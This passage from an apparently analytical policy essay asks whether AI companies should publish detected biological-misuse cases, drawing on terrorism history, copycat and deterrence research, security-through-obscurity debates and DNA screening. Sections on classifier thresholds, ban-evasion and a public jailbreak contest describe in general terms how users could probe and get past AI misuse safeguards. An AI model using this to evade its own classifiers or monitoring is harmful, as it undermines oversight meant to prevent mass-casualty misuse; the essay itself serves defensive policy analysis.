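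Zawahiri did not name the people who had voiced this concern. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, says instead that the group became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet is right, publicity would still have played a part, but through news of a deadly attack rather than a politician's warning.

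The memo is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because a terrorist leader described one in a private message, but it probably overstates the effect. Pita and Gunaratna report that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s, before both Cohen's broadcast and the Tokyo attack, already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) likewise describes the group's work as the result of a longstanding ambition, and notes that bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Western alarm therefore seems more likely to have directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons than to have created it. Zawahiri may also have stressed the enemy's fear of these weapons because it was a good argument for persuading a colleague to pursue them.

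The memo refers to general alarm from officials, not to reports of people who tried and failed. The claim that biological weapons were easy to make is what caught Zawahiri's attention. Anthropic's five cases do not give that impression, since they describe trained scientists with institutional support. Press coverage of ChatGPT in July 2026 came closer to doing so by suggesting that a secondary-school pupil could have followed some of the answers.

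The programme failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who could not get a dangerous strain of anthrax, complained about money and lost the job in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 forced him to abandon the laboratory.

Some experts take al-Qaeda's programme more seriously. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, calls it "sophisticated" in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center and compares the planned attack in scale to 9/11. An official US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought. But there is no good public evidence that al-Qaeda ever had a usable weapon. Officials' alarm did little harm to al-Qaeda's enemies, mainly because the group could not find the right people. Zawahiri had told Atef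 that looking for a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. A group that could get much of a specialist's advice from an AI model might get further than al-Qaeda did.

### The Oregon salad bars

Health officials kept quiet about one attack for fear of imitators. In 1984, members of a religious commune put salmonella on restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500 people, and 751 people fell ill. The commune wanted to keep local voters at home during a county election.

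The scientific report on the outbreak did not appear until August 1997, when a leading medical journal published *Intentional Restaurant Salad Bar Contamination* (Török et al., 1997). By most accounts, the investigators had held it back because they worried about copycats. They changed their minds after the Tokyo attack, when it seemed more important that doctors could recognise a deliberate outbreak.

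Nobody is known to have copied the attack during those years, but that doesn't show that the delay worked, because the attack was never a secret. The commune's leader accused his former aides of it at a press conference in 1985, newspapers covered the story, and two of the culprits went to prison. No wave of imitators followed the article in 1997 either, so the episode gives no sign that the scientific details made a difference in either direction.

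Local health officials at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and only a criminal investigation established the real cause. Because of the delay in publication, investigators elsewhere had no full account for more than a decade of how their colleagues had ruled out the ordinary explanations and still missed the attack. An AI company that keeps a case secret after journalists have reported it would, in much the same way, withhold details that could help investigators in order to avoid encouraging attackers.

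### Which crimes people copy

Aircraft hijackings are probably the most useful comparison, because they were rare, frightening and heavily reported, and many of them failed. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper hijacked an airliner in the north-western United States, collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted out. More than a dozen people tried something similar the following year.

The sociologist Robert Holden studied American hijackings between 1968 and 1972 and reported in 1986 that successful ones led to more attempts of the same kind. He found no such effect from failed ones. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero reached a similar conclusion in 2005 from a much larger set of 1,101 attempts around the world since 1931. They found that hijackings became more frequent after several successful ones close together, but not after several failed ones.

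This is encouraging for companies that want to publish foiled attempts, but they need to be careful about what they count as foiled. The blocked chikungunya request was a failure for the user, while the operator's quick return and the finished orthopoxvirus application look more like successes. Those details could encourage other attackers, but they also make Anthropic's report honest and useful to other companies. A headline such as "chatbot provided biological weapons instructions" could also encourage attackers, and it is little use to anyone trying to stop the next attempt.

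Research on mass shootings is less settled. In 2015, Sherry Towers and colleagues used a statistical model of American mass killings to estimate that each one committed with a gun raised the chance of another for about 13 days and led to roughly 0.3 more on average. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek concluded in 2018 that clusters of mass killings could be due to chance. Neither analysis can easily separate the effect of news coverage from other causes of clustering.

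The economist Michael Jetter used natural disasters to study how television coverage of al-Qaeda affected its attacks. A large disaster elsewhere leaves less news time for terrorism, so al-Qaeda gets less coverage for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour. In 2017 he estimated that one minute of coverage in a half-hour programme led to about one more attack during the following week. An attack within a week must already have been in preparation, however, so Jetter probably measured decisions about timing more than new interest in terrorism. The coverage also publicised al-Qaeda by name, whereas Anthropic avoided naming the laboratories in its biology cases.

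Researchers have measured imitation most carefully in suicide. A 2020 meta-analysis by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after news of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect. The comparison with weapons is loose, because suicide has very different motives and is not a crime in most countries, but the findings suggest that leaving out the method removes much of the danger, even when everybody hears the news.

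Nearly all past imitations of biological attacks have been hoaxes. After the American anthrax letters of 2001, people around the world sent tens of thousands of harmless powders and threats, which required no skill, whereas hardly anyone could have copied the real attack. A widely reported misuse case might similarly lead thousands of people to ask a chatbot about germs as a joke, or to see whether it would answer. They would add to *N* without adding much danger, except by making it harder for reviewers to find a serious user among them.

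### What makes people fear detection

The evidence that publicity discourages attackers comes mostly from criminology. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013) found that increasing police presence consistently deters crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of another of his reviews, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

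In one randomised trial, the police roughly doubled their patrols in some high-crime spots and left patrols unchanged in others. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% in the places with extra patrols. In a later chapter with the same title, Nagin describes nine evaluations of this approach, seven of which found significant reductions. Little of the crime moved to nearby areas, but people trying to misuse AI can switch chatbots much more easily than criminals can switch neighbourhoods.

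In the model, publicity breaks even if it reduces the share of people who try by 9%, and these falls are about that size. But the experiment doubled the number of patrols, while a company that publishes a report only tells people about the monitoring it already does.

Nagin also distinguishes two ways the police might deter crime. An officer on a street corner acts as what Nagin calls a sentinel, discouraging a robbery before it happens. A detective who solves the crime afterwards could discourage the next robber, but Nagin finds limited evidence that this works. A classifier that visibly refuses a user's request resembles the officer on the corner. A report published months after a ban is more like news of the detective's success, so the strongest findings on deterrence do not apply to it very well.

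Wartime Denmark provides another reason for caution. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, changed much less. Misusing a chatbot from home is more like fraud than robbery, so the threat of being caught may do less to deter it.

Hidden detection can still deter attackers if enough of them know it exists. LoJack, a radio transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars, is hidden so that thieves cannot tell which cars have one. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt reported in 1998 that car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was available, while other crimes hardly changed. Thieves had apparently learned that any car they stole might lead the police to them. An AI company could likewise announce that it monitors accounts but not disclose what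 its staff look for.

To deter people, detection must also lead to something unpleasant. Nagin cites a trial in which courts threatened people with a short prison term if they did not pay their fines. The threat worked so well that the researchers called it "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that a certain but painless consequence would not have had this effect. Losing a chatbot account is fairly painless for someone who can open another one. A thief whose stolen car leads the police to his garage has much more to worry about, and so would an AI user who expected to be reported to the police.

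### How people revise their estimates

A published case can discourage someone only if he hears about it, comes to believe that detection is more likely, and gives up as a result. Economists and criminologists have studied the second step by asking people, usually young offenders, how likely they think arrest is, then asking again after some of them have committed crimes.

*Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (Lochner, 2007) used two surveys that followed young people over time. Young men who committed crimes without getting arrested lowered their estimate of the risk of arrest, and those who were arrested raised it. Information from random other people had no detectable effect. The working paper behind the article (Lochner, 2003) adds that people do respond to a sibling's arrest and commit less crime after their own arrest.

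Even being arrested does not much change a person's estimate of the chance of getting caught. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran studied adolescents who had committed serious offences, most of them felonies. Schubert and Mulvey report in *On Deterrence* that these adolescents raised their estimate by about 5% per arrest on average, and lowered it when they got away with a crime.

These results weaken the case for publicity. A company that publishes nothing still gets any deterrent effect that a ban has on the person banned. Publicity adds only the effect on other people, and Lochner could not detect an effect of that kind. If an offender's own arrest changes his estimate of the risk of arrest by only about 5%, a newspaper story about somebody else's ban is unlikely to cut the share of people who try by a quarter, as the case reports do in the illustrative model.

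A report could change more minds about AI companies than about the police, because car thieves have had plenty of practice at judging the police, while hardly anybody has much experience of how AI companies monitor their users. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga analysed repeated interviews with high-risk young people in Denver and found that they revised their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way, combining what they already believed with new experience and observation. If people do this, those with weaker beliefs should change them more. Suppose someone thinks an AI company detects 20% of attempts, and is about as sure of this as if he had seen two out of ten attempts detected. If he learns of one more detected attempt, his estimate rises to 3 in 11, or about 27%. Had he seen twenty out of a hundred detected, it would rise only to 21 in 101, or just under 21%.

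A careful reader would discount the report, however, because a company can describe only the attempts it found. Five detected cases would be evidence of excellent monitoring if there had been six attempts, but not if there had been five hundred, and Anthropic does not know the total. Learning how long some users went unnoticed may even lower a reader's estimate of how likely detection is.

Researchers also disagree about whether official policy affects people's beliefs about the risk of punishment at all. *Arrested Development*, a critique of deterrence research, maintains that no earlier study had found any link between the real risk of punishment and the risk people perceive. It counts Lochner's article among those studies, yet Lochner reports that perceived risk was positively correlated with local arrest rates. The critique's claim therefore seems overstated, though the link may be too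 weak to matter much for policy.

A change in belief does not always change behaviour. Randi Hjalmarsson found that when young American men reached the age at which adult courts try them, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points on average. There was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. The certainty of punishment can matter far more than its severity and still have only a small effect. Tyler (2024) accepts that perceived risk often deters people but describes the effect as typically weak, citing a 1993 study in which perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

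### From car thieves to biological attackers

All of this research concerns people who commit common crimes, usually for money, excitement or status. Someone who has decided to kill on a large scale might accept a risk that would deter nearly any thief. A ban from using a model may not deter a state laboratory at all if it can regain access.

The hijacking study by Dugan and her colleagues is one of the few that directly compares committed attackers with other offenders. They found that measures such as metal detectors at airports made ordinary hijackings less likely, but they found no significant reduction in hijackings with a terrorist purpose. Terrorist hijackings were a minority of the total, which makes an effect harder to detect, and the terrorists of the 1970s often wanted publicity and prisoner releases rather than mass death. Even so, the study is a better guide to committed attackers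 than any survey of teenagers, and it suggests that publicity would discourage them less than it would discourage other people.

Would-be biological attackers also differ from thieves in how they learn. A burglar learns the risk by committing burglaries, and each success makes him more confident. A person planning one large attack has no such record, so he may pay closer attention to what happened to others. He would also lose more from early detection, since a ban followed by a police visit could end a project that had taken years. A published case could therefore deter a careful planner more than one would expect from research on ordinary crime, though nobody appears to have tested this.

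Publicity is probably most likely to deter people with a passing interest, such as a student who is curious about poisons but doesn't want trouble with the police. Because these people account for many of the attempts but little of the danger, deterring them could greatly reduce the number of attempts while barely reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Any attempts that publicity inspires would likewise add more to the total than to the danger, since most people who get the idea from the news could not carry it out.

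Real attempts are too rare for counting them to show whether publicity attracts or discourages attackers. Suppose there were really 4 undetected attempts a year under secrecy and 3.3 under publicity, as in the model, and a researcher could count them all. If the attempts were independent of each other, she would need well over a century of data under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

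The available evidence suggests that one more report of a familiar kind of attempt probably has little effect on how many people consider it or how many try. The headlines of 2026 have already publicised the idea, and few determined attackers will give up because a stranger lost an account. Whether the report does good or harm therefore probably depends on its effect on detection, because even a small loss in detection can outweigh the other two effects. However, the first report of a kind of attack new to the public could raise *N* sharply.

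AI companies could use surveys to start learning how their threat reports affect readers' beliefs about the chance of detection. Nagin lists measuring people's perceptions as a priority for deterrence research. A company could show a report to a randomly chosen half of a large group of volunteers, then ask everyone how likely they think it is that the company would notice someone misusing its model. The volunteers probably wouldn't include terrorists. But if those who read a report full of bans and loopholes thought detection was less likely than those who hadn't read it, the company would have a good reason to rewrite the report before publishing it.

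## Do safeguards work better when their workings are secret?

In the arithmetic model of undetected attempts, a drop of a few percentage points in detection cancelled all the gains from publicity. How much a company can safely publish therefore depends on how far its detection relies on users not knowing how it works. Most computer security specialists think hiding how a defence works is a poor way to protect anything. But their best examples are ciphers, and a filter for biological misuse is harder to protect than a cipher.

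### Where a cipher keeps its secret

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy who steals it gains nothing important. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's later, blunter version, "The enemy knows the system being used."

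In a cipher that meets this requirement, the only secret is the key, a number known to just the sender and receiver. Anyone can read the design of the AES cipher, which the US government chose after an open competition and which protects much of the internet's traffic. Its shortest keys are 128 binary digits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys of that length. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

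A stolen key is very easy to replace, whereas replacing a stolen design means changing every machine that uses it. An attacker who guesses a key wrong also learns nothing about the right key except that it is a different number.

### What a misuse detector has instead of a key

A classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a message, is hard to keep secret, even though it might seem the closest thing the classifier has to a key. The threshold is one number on a short scale, and every refusal reveals something about it. If a user could finely control how suspicious a text looked, each attempt would halve the range in which the threshold could lie, and ten attempts would narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. Real users have much cruder control over how their words look to a classifier, so they would need more attempts, but they could still tell when they were getting closer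 to the threshold.

The classifier's internal settings are much harder to guess, because it learns them from many harmful and harmless examples. A company can also change them by retraining the classifier, although it then has to test the new version. But a user who doesn't know the settings can still get past the classifier by finding one request that it fails to block.

His attempts do risk a ban. Someone with a stolen encrypted file can guess keys at home for years, but a person testing Claude has to use a service that Anthropic monitors. If each blocked request had a 20% chance of getting him banned, he would have only about an 11% chance of keeping his account after ten of them. If the chance were 2%, he would have about an 82% chance. A secret threshold is therefore much more useful to a company that also limits how often people can test it. Enforcing such a limit is hard. The operator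 of the chikungunya platform was back within days under new identities.

Spam filters have long faced this problem. SpamAssassin, a free filter released in 2001, publishes its rules and the number of points each one adds to a suspicious email, so spammers can test their messages against it before sending them. People who run mail servers can respond by changing the points and training part of the filter on their own users' mail, which spammers can't see. An AI company could similarly describe how its classifier works but hide the training examples and exact settings, and retrain it often enough that known ways of evading it stop working.

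A random choice is the part of a misuse detector that could most resemble a cryptographic key. If reviewers read a random sample of messages, nobody can predict which ones will be chosen, even if they know which were chosen before. If reviewers read one message in a thousand, a user who sent 3,000 messages would have about a 95% chance of having at least one read.

But the reviewer might see nothing wrong with that one message, since a dangerous project can consist of harmless-looking questions. ChatGPT also receives 2.5 billion requests a day, so reviewing one in a thousand would mean reading 2.5 million messages daily. A company would have to draw its sample from conversations that software had already marked as advanced biology, and read enough of each to understand it. Honest biologists would lose some privacy as a result.

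### When disclosure helps the defence

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tries to explain when each is right. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders by showing them how to repair the weakness or by telling more of them that it exists.

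Publishing makes sense when a disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, which Swire calls the open source case. In the military case, disclosure helps attackers but not defenders, so secrecy is better. When disclosure would help both sides a lot, defenders have to try to share the information only with allies. Disclosing information that is already public makes little difference to either side.

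Whether secrecy helps a safeguard depends on how often an attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but after that he and his friends will walk round it. The owner can surprise them again only by digging new pits. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire wrote that secrecy tends to fail in computer security because attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt, and tell one another what they have learned.

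A hidden camera is different because a trespasser can walk past it every night without learning it exists. When the security writer Adam Shostack discussed the 2004 article on his blog, Swire replied that surveillance was the one clear area where keeping methods secret was the whole point.

An AI company has both kinds of defence. A refusal is like the pit, since the user notices it at once and can try another way round. Account monitoring is like the camera, because even a banned user doesn't learn what gave them away. The signals that investigators look for are therefore likely to stay secret longer than the classifier's limits. Swire points out that intruders can discover a camera if the owner publishes its pictures, and a detailed threat report can reveal monitoring in the same way.

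The answers to Swire's questions differ for the four kinds of information that a company holds after detecting a misuse attempt. Since the headlines of 2026, it is mostly public knowledge that such attempts occur, so another announcement would make little difference to attackers or defenders.

An account of what happened in a case can help both defenders and attackers. Describing the general field and how the model helped would let other companies look for similar projects, but it might also give somebody an idea. Publishing the techniques is closer to the military case, because they could help an attacker a great deal and the few defenders who need them can get them privately.

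Publishing a user's name would teach other attackers little about the company's defences, although it could warn the user's associates. The police and other AI companies are the defenders who can use the name, and a company usually knows how to reach them. Swire thinks secrecy suits situations like this, where a defender can identify her allies and they can act on what she tells them. Swire's model does not include the harm that publication could do to an innocent scientist, which is a separate and stronger reason to withhold the name.

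Some details of a company's detection methods are safer to publish than others. A broad description of suspicious behaviour could help hundreds of small firms that belong to no private network, and Swire thinks disclosure works best when there are many such outsiders. The classifier's exact threshold would help hardly any of them, because each company's classifier scores texts differently, but it could save an attacker a lot of trial and error. A company could reasonably publish how often its classifier misses dangerous requests in tests. An attacker could learn his odds from that figure but not how to improve them, and customers and governments could use it to judge whether the classifier is good enough.

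### The case against obscurity in AI

Hall and colleagues, three computer scientists at New York University, argue that AI developers should learn from the security community's long dispute over secrecy. They accept that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it gives people a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding flaws.

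Hall and colleagues' main example is anonymised data. Around the turn of the century, companies and governments published census records, film-viewing histories and other personal data after removing the names. Researchers then showed publicly that they could identify some of the people. Experts had already doubted anonymisation, but Hall and colleagues say it took working attacks to change what organisations did. The attacks also encouraged work on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published statistics can reveal about one person. But nobody could take back the data already published.

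Hall and colleagues also want developers to say exactly what their systems do not protect against. Anthropic partly did this when it explained that its classifier was built to keep novices away from known weapons. The explanation may have encouraged a few trained scientists, but governments also learned from it that the classifier alone would not stop such scientists.

At least one company has publicly tested a classifier whose general design was known. In early 2025 Anthropic published a paper on what it calls constitutional classifiers, which learn from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. It then invited the public to spend a week trying to get past them. The 339 participants together spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them passed all eight levels, including one who used the same method on every level.

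Publishing the design did not make Anthropic's classifier useless, since nearly everyone in the contest failed to defeat it. Four successes in a week would still be too many if a success meant a biological weapon. Nobody ran the same contest with a secret design for comparison. Anthropic learned about the weaknesses from people who wanted to report them, which would have been much less likely if it had kept everything secret.

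Publishing an unrepaired weakness is more dangerous than publishing a design. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack. Hall and colleagues might agree, since they report that most security researchers prefer to warn the developer before publishing.

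But a private warning works only if the developer acts on it. In the same 2001 draft, Swire expects companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security wanted reports of network failures kept from the public, in case they gave terrorists a "virtual road map". *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (Schneier, 2004) answered that secrecy usually provides only a false sense of security.

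*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) argues that revealing a known weakness can do more good than harm if the target would otherwise remain badly defended. Its example is a series of government reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants, which helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. By this reasoning, a company has a good case for keeping a weakness in its classifier secret for a while if it is already repairing it, but a much worse case if it has known about the weakness for a year and done nothing.

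### Does the danger of a catastrophe change the answer?

Hall and colleagues note that some people oppose openness about AI because they fear its spread could threaten humanity's existence. They write that such fears "do not have an analogue in security", but don't discuss how this difference affects their argument. The security community learned much of what it knows from failures, some of them very expensive. People cannot learn about biological defences this way if one failure could start a pandemic, even one that humanity would certainly survive.

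The difference therefore weakens the argument for letting everyone attack a safeguard and then fixing the flaws they find, but it gives little support to relying on secrecy. A defence that fails when one employee reveals how it works is also more dangerous when the worst outcome is a pandemic than it would be on a dating website. A company can get many of the benefits of outside scrutiny by letting vetted testers attack the safeguard before it releases the model.

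The claim that security has no analogue is also a bit too strong. Protecting the computers that control nuclear weapons is a security problem with catastrophic stakes, and governments keep many of the details secret but do not rely on secrecy alone. Many American nuclear weapons cannot be armed without a code, so a thief who knew how the lock worked would still need the code.

Hall and colleagues mention another difference, which matters more for classifiers. AI developers train systems to score well on some measure, and people who know the measure can game it. Publishing every detail can therefore make the system less useful. Hall and colleagues say this problem has no good analogue in security research, but spam filters and banks' card-fraud detection systems seem fairly good analogues, and the people who run them usually keep at least the tuning private.

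### What game theory says about showing your defences

Economists and engineers have studied mathematically whether a defender should reveal her plans. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides her resources among several targets and an attacker who can attack only one. The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected payoff, which is its value to him multiplied by his chance of success. The defender knows what she stands to lose at each target but is unsure how much the attacker values it.

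In this model, the defender does better if her choices are public, because she can then influence where the attacker goes. She may even want to leave a minor target weakly protected, since making it safer could send him to a more important one. Claude's classifiers similarly steered the bird flu researcher towards weaker AI models.

Bier also finds that one defender protecting all the targets does better than several who each protect their own. That is discouraging for AI companies, because each can reduce its own problem by sending dangerous users to a competitor. Bier's model excludes hackers who attack the best-defended systems for the challenge, but some people try to get past chatbots' safeguards for that reason.

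Secrecy becomes more attractive when the attacker doesn't know how strong the defender is. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) reports that truthful disclosure is best when the defender has no private information and telling the truth costs no more than hiding it. If the attacker is unsure about the defender's costs or the quality of her defences, the defender can sometimes gain by appearing to be a different type of defender. However, in a version where the attacker sees each defensive choice one period later, hiding or lying about those choices can help the defender for only one period. A company is in a similar position if people can test its classifier every day.

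Guo, An and colleagues give a small example in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*. A police force must protect three districts and has either one patrol or two, with equal probability. If an attack on district A or B succeeds, the attacker gains 12 and the police lose 12. In district C, each figure is 2. If a patrol is in the district he attacks, neither side gains or loses anything.

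Suppose the force has two patrols and announces its plan. Its best plan is to cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. The attacker then expects to gain 1.5 wherever he goes (12 × 1/8 at A or B, 2 × 3/4 at C), and the police expect to lose 1.5.

Now suppose the police hide one of their two patrols. A force with only one patrol would cover A half the time and B the other half, but this force always covers both. The attacker can't tell which force he faces, so he thinks an attack on A or B has a 1 in 4 chance of success and is worth 3 to him. An attack on C is worth only 2, so he attacks A or B, where a patrol is certain to be waiting, and the police lose nothing.

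The result changes if the two sides' interests are less directly opposed. Guo and colleagues suppose the police gain 8 if they meet the attacker in C, while his payoffs stay the same. Under the announced plan he is equally happy to attack any district, and by assumption he then picks the one the police prefer. The police expect 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4, or 0.5, more than the zero they get from hiding a patrol.

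| Expected payoff to a force with two patrols | Announces its plan | Hides one patrol |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's gain is always the police's loss | −1.5 | 0 |
| The police also gain 8 by meeting the attacker in C | 0.5 | 0 |

A force with only one patrol expects to lose 6 in every version. Secrecy helps only the stronger force, and only because the attacker thinks that force might be weak. An AI company with excellent monitoring could therefore gain by letting determined attackers underestimate it, but a company with poor monitoring can't.

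Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy tends to be better when one side gains roughly what the other loses. That fits a terrorist and an AI company quite well but fits a curious student poorly, since both the student and the company would be better off if he never tried. Their game also requires the attacker to attack somewhere, so it cannot show whether appearing strong would have deterred him altogether. A company that hides the strength of its safeguards to trap determined attackers gives up some of its power to discourage everyone else.

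### Hidden trackers in cars

A company may be able to avoid part of this trade-off by publicising its monitoring while hiding which users it is watching. The best evidence for this comes from Ayres and Levitt's study of LoJack, a hidden car tracker. A few trackers might protect everybody's cars, because thieves can't tell which cars have them.

Ayres and Levitt compared American cities that got the tracking system at different times. When one more car in every hundred had a tracker, car theft fell by about 20% in large cities and about 5% in the rest of the state. In the central cities, three trackers prevented about one theft a year. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because most of the prevented thefts would have been of other people's cars.

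An effect that large from so few trackers is surprising, and the study was not a randomised experiment. But professional thieves steal many cars. If one car in fifty has a tracker, a thief who steals a hundred has about an 87% chance of taking at least one that leads the police to him. Closing one busy garage could also prevent many thefts.

The economist Marco Gonzalez-Navarro later studied a programme in Mexico in which Ford fitted LoJack trackers to certain new models in some states, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. Thefts of those cars fell by about half, but some thefts moved to states outside the programme. The trackers were still very effective, but they mainly benefited the people who had them.

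An AI company could similarly announce that it investigates a random sample of advanced biology users without revealing who is in it. Users would gain nothing by avoiding particular words, because the company would not select them by their wording. Like the car thief, they would face a greater risk the more they used the service. Someone who needed only one answer would face little risk, so the sample could add to the classifier but not replace it.

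### Two ways to screen DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can choose between a screening system with a hidden list of hazards and one open to inspection.

SecureDNA, a free service developed by biologists and cryptographers, conceals its list of hazardous sequences. The DNA company's software cuts each order into short pieces and scrambles them before sending them to SecureDNA's servers, which compare them with a list scrambled in the same way. SecureDNA does not learn what the customer ordered, and the company cannot read the list. The designers have published how the system works, and they divide the secret key among several servers so that no single operator can use it alone. The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely, although the list is also secret and would be much harder to replace than a key if it leaked.

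A scientist who discovers a new danger could ask SecureDNA to add it to the list without telling the world what it is. That would have suited the botulinum sequence. But outsiders can't easily check the list for mistakes. If it wrongly includes a harmless sequence, a vaccine researcher may have her order delayed and be unable to find out why.

The Common Mechanism, which IBBIS maintains, is free software that any DNA company can download, read and run on its own computers. Researchers can check it for errors, and a small company can use it without trusting anyone else's server. But a malicious customer can also download it and privately test a planned order any number of times. SecureDNA can at least limit how many queries a user makes.

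There appears to be no public comparison of how many dangerous orders each system would catch. Hiding the list should help most against a skilled attacker who would otherwise test his order in advance. However, most of the dangerous organisms are already on public government lists, and a less skilled attacker could look for a company that does not screen orders. Persuading such companies to start screening would probably do more good than hiding the list, and they may be more willing to adopt software they can inspect and run for free. An open design also allows a particular flaw to be kept secret temporarily, as when the Microsoft-led team had screening programs repaired before it published.

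Large AI companies run their own classifiers, so they can keep the settings secret without preventing anyone from using the protection. A small developer that can't afford to build one is in much the same position as a small DNA company. It can either adopt an open classifier, which attackers can study on their own computers, or send its users' messages to a larger company and trust a filter it isn't allowed to inspect.

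## Which attackers can be deterred, and by what?

The people who might misuse an AI model for biology range from scientists in a state weapons programme to a teenager curious about ricin. They differ in what they want and what they have to lose, so news of a ban could frighten some of them and only inform others.

### State programmes

*Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024) is a collection of essays for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, on how to discourage governments from developing biological weapons. In one essay, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane write that a state may develop these weapons because it suspects a rival has them, wants to attack without admitting it, or wants a cheaper deterrent than a nuclear bomb. Large government organisations can also drift into developing them without a decision by political leaders.

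Yassif and her co-authors think it may be impossible to stop a state by limiting its capabilities, because states have money and trained scientists. They would instead make biological weapons riskier for states to pursue. Transparency would make the work harder to hide, attribution would identify whoever was behind an outbreak, and accountability would mean punishing them.

Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's September report, puts more faith in denying access. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing banned biological weapons, which makes it "imperative" to keep their researchers away from the most capable models. If Claude would speed up a weapons programme, withholding it is worthwhile even if the scientists are undeterred and carry on without it. But a state laboratory can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so denying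 it access probably delays its work at best. Many of the scientists who lose access also have nothing to do with weapons. Most of the research Anthropic found when it searched for adversarial states' institutions was ordinary civilian science.

State laboratories and intelligence agencies almost certainly read reports like Anthropic's to learn how an American company catches their scientists. The reports probably don't frighten them, since the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of being banned.

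Even so, evading a defence takes time and money, and may force an attacker to accept a worse weapon. Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, calls this "deterrence by difficulty" in his essay for Paxton's collection. If part of the defence is secret, the attacker can't be sure what he has to evade.

Company reports might also make state research more transparent. Under the treaty that bans biological weapons, governments are meant to exchange forms describing their biodefence research and other relevant work. Only a little over half did so in the years before the essays appeared, and nobody regularly checks the answers. Clarisse Bertherat and three colleagues at the UN's disarmament research institute suggest also watching public sources, such as scientific papers and purchases of specialised equipment, though they doubt that any of these alone would prove a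 state was developing a weapon. An AI company may see grant applications or progress reports that never become public, but this evidence would also be inconclusive on its own, because so much of the research is dual use.

Attribution can deter only a state that wants to hide its responsibility. Lewis guesses that the chance of attacking secretly accounts for about half the appeal of biological weapons, and that attribution could remove at most half of that. Good attribution might therefore reduce biological weapons activity by up to 25%, though he also gives a lower figure of 10%. He expects more from intelligence that exposes hidden programmes, because it can also deter a state that would use the finished weapon openly. Anthropic's discoveries are closer to that kind of intelligence because they concern early-stage research.

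### Naming a country

In a 1961 article, Fred Iklé, later the director of the US arms control agency, asked what should happen after someone detects a breach of an arms control agreement. He thought critical speeches and editorials would hardly hurt the violator, because the world soon forgets. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, who revisits the article in Paxton's collection, stresses that condemnation has to come with consequences. For example, after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats.

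Anthropic named no country in its biology cases. Readers can narrow down the candidates, but each candidate's government can say that the report is about another country. Other governments therefore can't use the report to decide whose diplomats to expel, and foreign universities don't know which institute to stop working with. Any serious penalty for the state involved has to come through the governments that Anthropic informed privately, which could raise the matter with that state or impose sanctions.

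The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* argues for a more public process. Countries can hold consultative meetings under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention to discuss a suspected breach. The publicity of these meetings could deter other governments from breaking the treaty, even though they are not trials. But a company can't call such a meeting, and a government that did would have to name a country and defend its evidence.

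Suspicions about biological weapons are often wrong, so public accusations based on them would often be wrong too. Paxton and Yassif (2024) cite a study of 44 countries that had come under suspicion since 1915. It concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

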